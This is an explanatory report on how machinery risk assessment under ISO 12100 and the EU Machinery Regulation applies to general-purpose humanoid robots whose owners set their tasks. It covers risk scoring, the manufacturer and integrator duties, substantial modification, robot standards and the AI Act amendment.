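# Risk assessment when a machine has no fixed intended use

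## How machinery risk assessment works and where it needs to know the use

In a machinery risk assessment, a manufacturer works out how a machine could injure people, how likely and severe those injuries would be, and what to change before anyone uses it. The assessment starts from a description of what the machine is for. The makers of a bread slicer, a forklift or a loom can state its job in a sentence, and most of the reasoning about its dangers follows from that sentence. Some companies now sell robots with the promise that the owner decides what the robot does and can change that decision an hour later. The procedure still applies to such a robot, but nobody can write the starting description in the usual way.

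The method in general use comes from ISO 12100, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2010. The Department of Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) has the same content. A companion report, ISO/TR 14121-2, adds scoring methods and a worked example, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) reproduces it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive.

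### Setting the limits

In machinery risk assessment, harm means physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a falling body. Anyone within reach of a hazard is in a hazardous situation, even if nothing happens to them. A hazardous event is one that turns that exposure into harm, such as the arm starting without warning or a load slipping. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. ISO 12100 covers only harm to people, while the Regulation also covers harm to domestic animals and property where appropriate.

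The definition of "machine" also includes a use. ISO 12100 defines a machine as an assembly of parts, at least one of which moves, "joined together for a specific application". The Regulation uses the same phrase, and even its clause on machines supplied without their software refers to "software intended for the specific application foreseen by the manufacturer".

The designer first determines the limits of the machine, meaning the uses, spaces, times and people the assessment covers. Use limits cover the operating modes and the users' age, strength, eyesight, hearing and training. They also cover bystanders, including visitors and children who know nothing about the machine. Space limits cover how far the machine moves and how much room people need around it. Time limits cover the working life of the machine and its parts, and the service intervals. Designers add any other relevant limits,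 such as the materials the machine will process or whether it can stand in the rain.

The use limits depend mainly on two definitions. In ISO 12100, intended use is use "in accordance with the information for use provided in the instructions". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but "which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Annex III of the Regulation defines both terms in nearly the same way, except that misuse is use not intended in the instructions, rather than use not intended by the designer. Under both documents, the maker writes the intended use and could write it very narrowly. The misuse clause limits the effect of doing so, because what people predictably do with a machine does not depend on the manual.

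The standard gives examples of the behaviour a designer should expect:

- an operator loses control of the machine, especially a hand-held or mobile one;
- someone acts on reflex when the machine malfunctions;
- someone is careless or not concentrating;
- someone takes the "line of least resistance" through a task;
- someone is under pressure to keep the machine running whatever happens;
- particular people, such as children or disabled people, behave in their own ways around it.

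A finished set of limits can be concrete and contain almost everything the later steps need. The worked example in ISO/TR 14121-2 is a moulding machine, a vertical spindle with a cutter that shapes the edges of wood. Its intended use is to profile square or rectangular pieces of wood, cork, chipboard, fibreboard or hard plastic. The operator is an experienced professional who stands upright and feeds the work by hand. The foreseeable misuse includes feeding it stone, metal, round pieces or wood with nails in it, fitting the wrong tools, and letting untrained people run it. The machine needs a clear, flat indoor area of at least three metres by three. It should last 20,000 hours, with a belt check every 500 hours. The designers also have accident statistics for this type of machine, which show that most reported injuries come from contact with the cutter after the workpiece kicks back or the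 tool snatches it.

### From hazards to a decision

Next the designer identifies the hazards across the machine's whole life, from transport and installation to scrapping. ISO 12100 requires the designer to identify the operations the machine will perform and the tasks people will perform around it, and lists sixteen categories of task, from setting and programming to clearing a jam. For each task, the designer considers what could hurt someone, both when the machine works normally and when it does not because a part has failed, the software has an error or the floor is damaged. Teams can work from the top down, starting with a checklist of injuries and looking for causes, or from the bottom up, starting with everything that can go wrong. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, checklists may be incomplete and inexperienced teams trust them too much. The text also describes hazard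 identification as the most important step, because nobody can reduce a risk they have not found.

In the third step, estimation, the assessor judges the severity and probability of harm for each hazardous situation. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid or limit the harm once it begins. The assessor considers both the most likely severity and the worst foreseeable severity, even if the worst is improbable. Numbers are often unavailable, so many estimates are judgements expressed in words. Under ISO 12100, a clean accident record is not evidence of low risk, which matters for any new kind of machine.

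The designer then evaluates the risk by deciding whether it has been reduced enough. The 2010 edition's test is "adequate risk reduction", defined by legal requirements and the current state of the art, with the risk at the lowest practicable level. It also requires the designer to consider what happens when non-professionals use a machine built for professionals. The designer may compare the machine with a similar one already on the market, but only if the intended use, the foreseeable misuse and the conditions of use are comparable. The standard gives the example of a band saw for meat and a band saw for wood. The two machines look alike, but the designer still has to assess the risks that come with the different material.

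If the risk from a hazard is still too high, the designer reduces it and repeats the assessment. Protective measures can create new hazards, which the designer adds to the list. When no measure is enough, the designer considers returning to the start of the flowchart and specifying the limits again, for example by excluding a material or a group of users.

### The order of risk reduction

The designer must apply protective measures in a fixed order:

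1. **Inherently safe design.** The designer changes the machine itself: no sharp edges, gaps too small for a hand to enter, low force, low mass, low speed. This is the only step that can remove a hazard altogether.
2. **Guards and protective devices.** A guard is a physical barrier. A protective device does the job another way, as a light curtain does when it stops the machine because someone has broken the beam.
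3. **Information for use.** Warnings, manuals and training cover the risks that remain.

The steps come in this order because the earlier ones are more reliable. A low-power motor stays low-power, but guards can fail or people can defeat them, and many users never read the manual. ISO 12100 therefore forbids designers from substituting information for the first two steps. It also requires them to consider how tempted people will be to bypass a safeguard, which they are more likely to do when it slows their work.

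ISO/TR 14121-2 groups risk reduction measures by the part of the risk they affect. Lowering the machine's energy mainly reduces the severity of harm. A fence reduces exposure but barely changes severity, because the arm behind it can still hit just as hard. A light curtain mostly makes the hazardous event less likely, and a manual mostly helps people avoid harm.

Few designers work through all this from scratch, because ISO 12100 is the top level, or "type-A" standard, in a family of standards, and sets out principles for every machine. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines, such as safety distances or two-hand controls. Type-C standards set detailed requirements for one kind of machine, such as industrial robots, textile machinery or industrial trucks. Where a type-C standard departs from the general ones, the type-C standard takes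 precedence. Its writers could be specific because they knew what the machine was for, and they had in effect already done much of the assessment.

### One arm, scored in three places

ISO/TR 14121-2 contains several scoring methods. In the one it calls a hybrid, the assessor gives each hazard four scores:

- **Severity (Se)** runs from 1, a scratch that first aid will cure, to 4, an irreversible injury after which the person can hardly return to work, if at all.
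- **Frequency of exposure (Fr)** runs from 2, for gaps of more than a year, to 5, for gaps of a day or less. The assessor may drop a level when each exposure lasts under ten minutes, unless the gaps are an hour or less.
- **Probability of the hazardous event (Pr)** runs from 1, negligible, to 5, very high.
- **Avoidance (Av)** takes one of three values: 1 if the person will probably avoid the harm, 3 if they possibly can, 5 if they cannot.

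The assessor adds the last three factors to get a class, Cl = Fr + Pr + Av, which represents the probability of harm. A matrix of severity against class then rates the risk as high, medium or low. The assessor scores each factor separately, using the worst credible assumption.

The scores below are for one hazard, being struck or crushed by a fixed robot arm that stacks boxes on pallets. The arm is heavy and fast, so severity is 4 wherever it stands. The scores are illustrative. In practice they would usually come from the integrator, the firm that builds the arm into a workplace.

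In a factory the arm works inside a fence, and opening the gate stops it. A trained technician goes in about once a week for twenty minutes, so frequency is 4. The gate switch is reliable and the technician locks the power off, so unexpected movement is rare and probability is 2. Avoidance is 1 because the case matches the scale's example for that score, in which a person will mostly avoid moving parts behind an interlocked guard even if the interlock fails. The three scores add up to a class of 7.

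Now a shop buys the same arm and fence to stack crates of drinks beside an aisle. Staff go in several times a day, for 15 minutes at a time, to pick up fallen bottles, so frequency rises to 5. The staff have had little training, and a child can follow them through the open gate and still be inside when someone shuts it and restarts the arm. Human error is now possible, so probability is 3. A small child would neither understand the danger nor get out of the way, so avoidance is 5. The three scores add up to a class of 13.

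In the third case the shop takes the fence down so that customers can help themselves.

| | Factory, fenced | Shop, fenced | Shop, no fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (Se) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Frequency (Fr) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability (Pr) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoidance (Av) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Class (Cl) | 7 | 13 | 15 |

Fifteen is the highest class the scale allows. The factory and the open shop differ in both use and fencing, so the middle column changes the use but keeps the fence. The change of use accounts for six of the eight points between the first and last columns, and the missing fence accounts for the other two. The arm's mass, speed, reach and software are the same in every column.

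A stricter team might give the technician a 3 for avoidance, which would raise the factory's score to 9 without changing the ranking. The report says that different teams will not always reach the same detailed results, and that scores can give a false impression of accuracy. Its simpler matrix, which uses only words, gives a similar result. It rates a possible death as medium risk in the factory, where it is "unlikely", and as high risk in the open shop, where it is "likely".

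### A standard under revision

ISO 12100 is being revised. According to DIN, the German standards body, the original plan was to amend only a few passages to suit the new Regulation, because more than 500 other standards refer to ISO 12100. By the end of 2023 that no longer seemed enough, and the ISO committee opened a limited revision of the whole text. The first draft appeared in January 2025. Members of CEN, the European standards committee, voted it down, and reviewers sent in nearly 900 comments. Late that year, most voting members in both ISO and CEN supported the second draft, but it failed under both organisations' counting rules and received about 400 more comments.

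The ballot on the third draft opened on 20 July 2026. Certifico (2026), an Italian technical publisher that follows the project, gives 15 September as the closing date. Its 22 September update lists no result.

One of the two main disputes is over guards for moving transmission parts such as belts and gears. The Regulation allows fixed guards or interlocking movable ones, while the second draft allowed other devices where guards were impractical. France raised this conflict with the Commission's machinery experts, who generally agreed that the text needed improvement, according to the draft minutes (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). The third draft seems to have settled the dispute by making interlocking guards the only alternative to fixed ones, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a comparison of the drafts by the safety-software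 firm IBF Solutions.

The other dispute, over "tolerable risk", is more directly relevant to machines with open uses. In its slides, *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), France objects to a new diagram of the whole process. France reads the diagram as letting manufacturers skip the reduction steps if they judge a risk tolerable, and expects some to take this as permission to build machines with risks they could have reduced. It wants the diagram to tie tolerable risk to residual risk, the risk left over after protective measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* includes a related complaint from the European Trade Union Confederation that the Regulation does not include the concept of tolerable risk and refers only to residual risk. France announced that it would vote no again unless there was progress on both disputes. IBF Solutions found the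 diagram unchanged in the third draft.

The wording is less permissive than the objection suggests. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3 / DIS ballot initiated 20.07.2026* (2026) reproduces the definition as a level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", with legal requirements as the minimum. A note adds that this is usually the point where further feasible measures would not significantly reduce the risk, which is close to the "lowest practicable level" of 2010. The early exit is not new, since the 2010 flowchart already lets a designer stop if the risk is low enough at the first assessment. The criterion, however, has changed from the state of the art to the values of society in a given context. That context is clear for a saw in a joinery, but if a robot might work in a nursery or a warehouse, somebody has to choose the context before the definition can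 be applied, and the obvious candidate is the manufacturer.

The delay matters legally because a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed for the purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. As Certifico notes, the 2010 edition does not have that status under the new Regulation, which may therefore start to apply without a harmonised type-A standard. The EU could list the 2010 edition as a stopgap. Not having one would have a limited effect, because a type-A standard does little on its own. The UK government (2026), whose separate rules list the same standard, states that applying type-A standards alone does not give a full presumption of conformity.

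The third draft's scope now covers machine learning, and the designer must consider the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence among the possible states of the machine. This helps more with a machine whose behaviour changes after sale than with a robot whose software never changes but whose owner can ask it to do anything. The draft still defines a machine as something assembled for a specific application.

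### What is missing when the use is open

A general-purpose robot is one that its maker sells for many tasks without specifying each one. The most familiar kind is the humanoid, which has a roughly human upper body and arms and moves on legs or wheels. Many such robots run on a learned controller, which is software that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. Engineers train it on data instead of programming it step by step. An owner can make a request that nobody at the manufacturer has tried, and the robot may well attempt it.

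A hypothetical two-legged humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, the averages in the IEEE's 2025 humanoid study. Its maker sells it to fetch, carry and tidy in homes and small businesses. It has an intended use in the legal sense because its instructions state one. But an assessor can learn much less from "fetch, carry and tidy" than from the moulding machine's description, because the robot may fetch a cushion or a pan of hot oil, and the room may be empty or have a toddler on the floor.

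Some inputs to a risk assessment are available even without a fixed intended use. The maker knows the robot's weight, reach, joint strength and battery contents, and a 66 kg robot falling over is a hazard whatever it was doing at the time. The assessment has gaps wherever a step depends on the task or the surroundings.

| Step | What the assessor needs | What is missing for the example robot |
|---|---|---|
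| Set the limits | Tasks, materials, places, users, likely misuse, working life | A list of tasks and objects; a boundary between use and misuse; the workload that determines wear |
| Identify hazards | The operations of the machine and the tasks of people near it | The operations, and with them every hazard that comes from what the robot holds or touches |
| Estimate risk | Severity, exposure, chance of a hazardous event, chance of avoiding harm | How often each task occurs, who is nearby, what is in the robot's hand, and accident records from similar use |
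| Evaluate risk | A criterion that fits the context, or a comparable machine with a comparable use | The context, and so any valid comparison |
| Reduce risk | The force and speed the job requires, the place where a guard can go, the remaining risks to warn about | A job that sets the force and speed; a fixed danger zone to enclose; the content of the warnings |
| Go round again | A change in the design or the limits that prompts a new assessment | The prompt, because a new task arrives as an owner's request and the maker may never hear of it |

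## Deciding who must assess a robot that arrives without a set task

Industrial robots do not have a fixed use either. ISO defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", and a factory can buy an arm to weld car doors and use it to stack boxes five years later. The robot industry largely solved this problem for factories long ago by dividing the risk assessment between two firms. The maker of a humanoid could point to this solution, but it works only where there is a second firm.

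### How the industry divides the work for robot arms

The safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the manufacturer and one for the integrator. ISO published the manufacturer's part in 2006 and the integrator's in 2011, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). Both now have 2025 editions. The introduction to Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), gives "the variable nature of hazards with different uses" as the reason for the split.

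The manufacturer assesses what stays the same wherever the arm goes, which an engineer can do before anyone has chosen a job for it. This includes the strength of the structure, what happens when the power fails, how far the arm travels after a stop command, and how reliable its safety functions are. A safety function, such as a speed limit, carries out a protective measure, and its failure could raise the risk. The 2025 edition also sorts robots into two classes and adds a test for the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert.

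The integrator assesses the application, meaning the robot with its tool, workpieces, task program and supporting equipment. In Part 2, ISO (2025) gives no complete list of significant hazards, because robots go into too many applications. Even applications of the same kind can carry different risks. ISO's example is handling, where the load may be small and harmful, such as a hot metal bolt, or large and harmless, such as a box of paper tissues. The integrator knows which load the robot will handle, and can choose suitable fences and speeds, check contact forces against limits for the human body, and write the handbook for the finished application. The user, normally an employer, then runs the application. One company can hold several of these roles, as a car maker does when it builds its own robot cells.

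The 2025 edition applies this logic to a popular product, the light, force-limited arms that manufacturers have for years sold as "collaborative robots" that can work beside people without a fence. ISO no longer uses the term in either part, because collaboration "relates to the application and not to the robot alone". An arm may have useful functions, such as a limit on its power and force, but only an application can be verified and validated as collaborative. A force-limited arm passing cardboard lids to a packer may need no fence, but the same arm holding a knife could need one.

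European law similarly distinguishes partly completed machinery from finished machinery. A bare robot arm is partly completed machinery, and its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, which covers only the safety requirements relevant at that stage. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, whoever completes the machine is its manufacturer, even if they build it only for their own use. They assess the finished machine, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. By signing, they take responsibility for the machine's compliance.

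### When the task arrives as a spoken request

The example robot stands in a flat, and the resident asks it to bring the pan from the stove. In ISO's terms this is a new application, with the pan as the workpiece and the request as the task program, though it will last only two minutes. An integrator would have examined the pan, the route and the toddler on the floor, then set a speed and tested it before the first run. But the flat has no integrator, the resident has neither the training nor the legal duty to do that work, and the maker does not know about the request. Nobody will do the integrator's half of the risk assessment unless the maker does it in advance, for tasks it cannot list.

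In a warehouse, the same humanoid can be assessed much more like an ordinary robot arm. The operator can hire an integrator, restrict the robot to moving plastic boxes from a shelf to a conveyor, keep visitors out and validate that one task. The old division of assessment work applies as long as the robot does only what the integrator tested. If a shift supervisor can ask it to do something else, that division no longer applies, even in a warehouse.

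ISO 10218 covers workplaces with working adults and no public access. It excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not address robots in homes. Part 2 does not cover the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform. Hartmann and colleagues note that the new edition deals with the misuse an integrator can reasonably foresee, but a home has no integrator.

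### Which legal description fits a humanoid

The duties in the Regulation depend on what kind of product the robot is. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the word "robot" has no function in the Regulation. Mahler compares ISO's general definition of a robot with the legal definition of machinery, looking at the drive system, programming and autonomy, and concludes that robots will regularly count as machinery unless an exclusion applies. The phrase "for a specific application" in the machinery definition is harder to apply to a general-purpose robot.

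The words "specific application" appear in the definition of machinery and in the clause on machines supplied without their software, which requires the manufacturer to have foreseen the application. Partly completed machinery cannot perform a specific application by itself and is "only intended to be incorporated into or assembled with" other machinery or equipment. How these provisions apply depends on what the manufacturer supplies.

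A bare humanoid robot has joints, hands, a battery and balance software, but no tasks. The developer who buys it writes the task software. The robot resembles partly completed machinery because it cannot yet do a job, but it needs no other machine to complete it. A bare industrial arm has to be bolted to something and given a tool, whereas a humanoid already has hands and legs and lacks only task software. If the maker sells it for warehouse picking, with the picking software to come from a partner, it is complete machinery and the maker must do the full assessment. If the maker has no application in mind, the robot fits neither category properly. The exclusion for research machinery covers only machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories.

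A humanoid whose task library only lets it load a dishwasher, fold towels and carry crates is the easiest case. The maker can describe each task and assess it much as the designers of the moulding machine did, so the robot is machinery with several applications.

The example robot is a humanoid with a learned controller, and whether it counts as machinery depends on how broadly "specific application" is read. On a narrow reading, "fetch, carry and tidy" is not a specific application, so the robot is not machinery. It is not partly completed machinery either, because the buyer uses it as it arrives. The main law on machine safety would then not cover the robot with the widest range of possible hazards. On a broad reading, general handling in homes and small businesses is specific enough, so the robot is machinery.

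The broad reading, which keeps machines with flexible behaviour in scope, is the better one. The Regulation's stated aim is a high level of protection, "in particular" for consumers and professional users. Mahler also describes its provisions on autonomous machines and on control systems that keep learning, which would make little sense if flexible behaviour took a machine out of scope. The broad reading is also the prudent choice for a maker, because doing some unnecessary paperwork is a less serious mistake than putting an unassessed machine in someone's home.

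Under the Regulation, a machine may go on sale only if it meets the safety requirements in its intended use "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". If there is no integrator to share the work of ensuring this, the maker must do all of it. The maker must also keep the technical file for at least ten years, show authorities the relevant source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance, and give non-professional users the essential safety information on paper. The limits on what the maker may state as the intended use are therefore very important.

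Another exclusion could take a home robot out of the Regulation. This exclusion covers household appliances "intended for domestic use" that fall under EU law on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is likely to be radio equipment. A robot that tidies living rooms is arguably a household appliance, but the argument is weaker for the example robot because its maker also sells it to small businesses. To rely on this exclusion, a maker would have to stop selling at least that model to small businesses, and would still have to meet the safety rules for electrical products.

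An importer or distributor counts as the manufacturer, with all the duties that brings, if it puts its own brand on a humanoid or modifies the robot in a way that might affect compliance.

### When a new skill reopens the assessment

A robot that gains skills after sale may stop matching its assessment. The Regulation deals with such changes through the term "substantial modification", and a change must meet every part of the definition:

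- someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine has gone on sale or into service;
- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- the new or increased risk requires either guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

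The person who makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer and must carry out a new conformity assessment. If the change affects only one machine in a larger assembly, the duty covers only that machine. Non-professional users who modify their own machine for their own use are exempt.

The table applies this to the example robot. The answers follow the wording of the Regulation.

| Change after sale | Substantial modification? | Who is responsible for assessing it |
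|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a task nobody has tried | No, because nothing in the robot has changed | The original maker, if the request was reasonably foreseeable |
| The maker sends out a planned update that adds a skill | No, because the maker planned it | The original maker, in the first assessment |
| A contractor retrains a shop's robot to carry heavier crates, and it now needs extra protection against falling over | Yes | The contractor |
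| A contractor adds a skill that creates a new hazard, but the only remedy is a warning | No, because the remedy is not on the list | Nobody clearly |
| A householder installs a controller from the internet | Possibly, but the householder is exempt | Nobody new |

The first row covers most of what a general-purpose robot does. The law requires an assessment to be reopened when the machine changes, but with a learned controller the use can change every hour without any change to the machine. The first assessment then covers new uses only as far as it anticipated what people would ask the robot to do.

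The Regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime includes digital modifications, such as updates, that the manufacturer foresees, and Mahler notes that the risk assessment must cover the machine's intended evolution. But the wording does not make clear how precisely the manufacturer must foresee a change. On a loose reading, a manufacturer could announce at launch that new skills will arrive every month and treat each one as planned. A stricter reading would cover only skills that the manufacturer described and assessed at the outset. The stricter reading fits the rest of the law better, because a manufacturer cannot assess changes that have not been described. Manufacturers can follow it without waiting for a court ruling by holding back each new skill until the risk assessment covers it.

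The test is odd because its result depends on the remedy as well as the danger, as the fourth row shows. Suppose a contractor teaches the robot to chop vegetables. If the right response is a sensor that stops the arm when a person comes close, and the sensor has to connect to the safety control system, the change is substantial. If no practical guard or sensor exists and the contractor relies on a warning, the change may not be substantial, even though the robot is more dangerous in this case. A distributor doing the same work would face a lower threshold, because a distributor's change only has to be one that might affect compliance.

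The Regulation also has no ready category for a skill sold as a separate product. Attachments that give a machine a new function count as "interchangeable equipment", which has its own safety duties. But the definition describes a device that the operator assembles with the machine, which hardly fits a download. Software can be a "safety component", but only if it performs a safety function and the machine can work without it. A towel-folding skill sold separately would normally fall into neither category.

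Official guidance may settle some of this. The Commission's editorial group lists substantial modification among its topics, but the four chapters available by 11 November 2026 covered cybersecurity, seats and seat belts, vibration, and overhead power lines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Explanations of AI-based safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The Commission's guide will not be binding, and the Regulation will start to apply whether or not the guide is complete.

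### Whether anyone outside the company checks

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment alone. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. For machines in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. For machines in Part B, the manufacturer can do without one if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

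Annex I has no entry for humanoids or for robots in general, but it lists systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions if their behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving. A humanoid could therefore reach the market on the maker's own assessment if a learned controller chooses its movements but conventional electronics limit its speed and force. One that relies on a self-evolving vision system to detect a child and stop would need a notified body to assess that system. The unfinished guidance should clarify whether a network counts as self-evolving if its training ended before sale.

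The Commission can add a category to Part A if the machines present a serious inherent potential risk and meet one further condition. One such condition is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new machines or technologies, which fits general-purpose robots fairly well. But the Commission must also consider past harm, known accidents and near misses, and at least four years of accident data, which home humanoids do not have. The European Commission's current study of accident data would not easily capture accidents involving these robots either. It concentrates on accidents at work because the format of the European Injury Database, which also covers accidents elsewhere, proved incompatible.

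### Which standard covers which place

Robot standards differ mainly by where the robot is used and who may be present, which is awkward for a machine that can walk from one location to another.

| Standard | Robots and places covered | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public | Published in 2025 | Public access, consumer products, hazards of moving about |
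| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including in homes | 2014 edition, with a revision for service robots more broadly | Industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that must actively balance, in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft | Homes and other non-industrial places; integration |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft | Robots already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 |

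ISO 25785-1 is the standard written with legged robots in mind. It should fill a gap because, according to the proposal BSI published as *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. Companies were already using balancing robots at their sites when BSI published the proposal.

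ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies to robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It is limited to industrial sites and refers readers elsewhere for household robots. Part 1 covers only the robot, and a separate Part 2 is to cover the integration of applications. The committee is repeating the division of labour from ISO 10218, along with its assumption that somebody will do the integrator's job. Until Part 2 exists, an integrator who puts a humanoid to work in a factory has no type-C standard written for that task.

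ISO 13482 is the closest fit for the example robot at home, because the 2014 edition includes mobile servant robots, which travel about and handle objects for people. It fits a robot stocking shelves in a small business less well, because it defines personal care as directly improving people's quality of life. The revision should remove that difficulty by widening the scope to service robots in general, but it will still have to cover tasks that its authors cannot list.

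ISO 25874 might eventually help with robots that move between settings. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a catalogue entry from the Albanian standards body DPS, describes it as a type-B standard for requirements common to both kinds of robotics. It covers service robots used with people of any age or ability. The comment period on the working draft closed on 4 January 2026. As a type-B standard, it would not set detailed requirements specific to humanoids, as a type-C standard does for a particular kind of machine such as a loom.

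In a corner shop, the example robot can move outside a standard's scope within an hour. At eight in the morning it unpacks deliveries in a stockroom that customers cannot enter, the sort of place the draft ISO 25785-1 covers. At nine the shop opens and the robot carries a crate into the aisle, among children, where the draft no longer applies. Both ISO 10218-2 and the draft ISO 25785-1 also exclude the hazards of loads that could be dangerous in themselves, such as acids. A maker that cites either standard has to prevent the robot from picking up such loads or assess them separately.

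The practical course is to assess the robot for the most demanding place it can reach, and to use each standard only for the hazards it covers. Even a listed standard may cover only part of what the new Regulation requires. The European Commission is reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards before listing them, and plans to attach restrictions to those that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

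### How the AI Act applies after the 2026 amendment

Until July 2026, a robot maker could expect to deal with both the EU's machinery regulation and its AI Act. The AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, and it listed machinery among the products whose AI would have to meet those duties directly. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the list of products for which the AI requirements come through the sector's own law. Only a few articles of the AI Act's high-risk regime still apply directly, including the article that sets out which systems are high-risk. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models remain responsible for the separate duties on those models.

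The Commission must now write the missing requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted in a law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight, and on monitoring products and reporting serious incidents after sale. The intended benefit, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, is that a manufacturer should not need separate assessments for the AI and the complete machine. EUROGIP adds that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

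Trade unions object to the interval. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no explanation, and there is no record that could establish the cause. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. The union federation industriAll Europe raises similar concerns about humanoids and warns that some high-impact applications could escape stricter oversight.

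The same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, the day equivalent requirements for machinery are due to apply. The delay is therefore less specific to machinery than the criticism implies, and existing machinery safety requirements continue to apply throughout. The unions have a stronger point about certainty, because the legal text for machinery, unlike that for the other products, still has to be written.

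The AI Act's definition of high-risk may leave a larger gap for humanoids. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product must also undergo a third-party assessment. Mahler likewise notes the link between notified bodies and the Act's criteria. The planned AI requirements cover only high-risk systems. If a humanoid's maker may assess it without a third party, the robot's learned controller could therefore fall outside those requirements even after 2028, however many tasks the robot can attempt. Adding humanoids to Part A of Annex I would make third-party assessment mandatory and could also make the AI requirements apply.

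The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, addressed the subject in its opinion *How to integrate thousands of humanoid robots in the near future* (2026). The committee started from industrial policy and set out to examine how Europe could remain competitive in humanoids as its population ages, along with the legal and ethical questions and the effects on workers.

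### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE procedure for machinery. At work, federal law puts the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The US standard for industrial robots, ANSI R15.06, adopts ISO 10218, and its Canadian counterpart is CSA Z434. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported in 2025 that both countries were working on adopting the new edition. The North American standards therefore divide duties between manufacturer and integrator in the same way, with the same limits.

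A humanoid robot sold to a household is a consumer product. Federal regulators can order recalls, and companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but no general federal rule requires a machinery-style risk assessment before the first sale. A maker still has good reason to do one, because a court may later ask what it knew about hazards such as a pan of hot oil.

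## Describing the use when the tasks cannot be listed

An assessor without a task list still has to write down the limits of the machine, because every later step refers to them. The limits can describe things other than tasks, such as the place, the people or the robot's strength. The table shows five ways to write them for the example robot, with illustrative figures.

| Way of writing the limits | Sample wording | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
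|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow declared use | "Moves plastic boxes from shelf to conveyor at one named site, with trained staff" | Task, load, place and people | Every other site and job |
| Families of tasks | "Fetches, carries and tidies objects" | The general kinds of movement | The object, the surroundings and who is nearby |
| Operating domain | "Works indoors on level, dry floors, among adults and children" | Places, people and conditions | What the robot does there |
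| List of exclusions | "Not for use on stairs or with hot liquids" | A few known dangers | Everything the author did not think of |
| Physical bounds | "Never walks faster than 0.5 m/s or lifts more than 3 kg" | The robot's walking speed and the weight of its load | What the load is, and what happens in a fall |

### How each one fails

Agility Robotics comes closest to a narrow declared use with Digit, its warehouse humanoid. Agility's *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a safety evaluation at a customer's fulfilment centre, conducted by a test laboratory that the US workplace safety regulator recognises. Agility acknowledges that such evaluations are site-specific. An assessor who knows the site, the staff and the job can fill most of the gaps that the example robot leaves, but this gets harder as the robot takes on more kinds of work. Agility has already extended Digit from sorting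 orders to recycling totes, the plastic bins that carry goods. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes plans to take it eventually into homes and hotels. Households cannot pay for a new evaluation with each new job, as a warehouse operator can.

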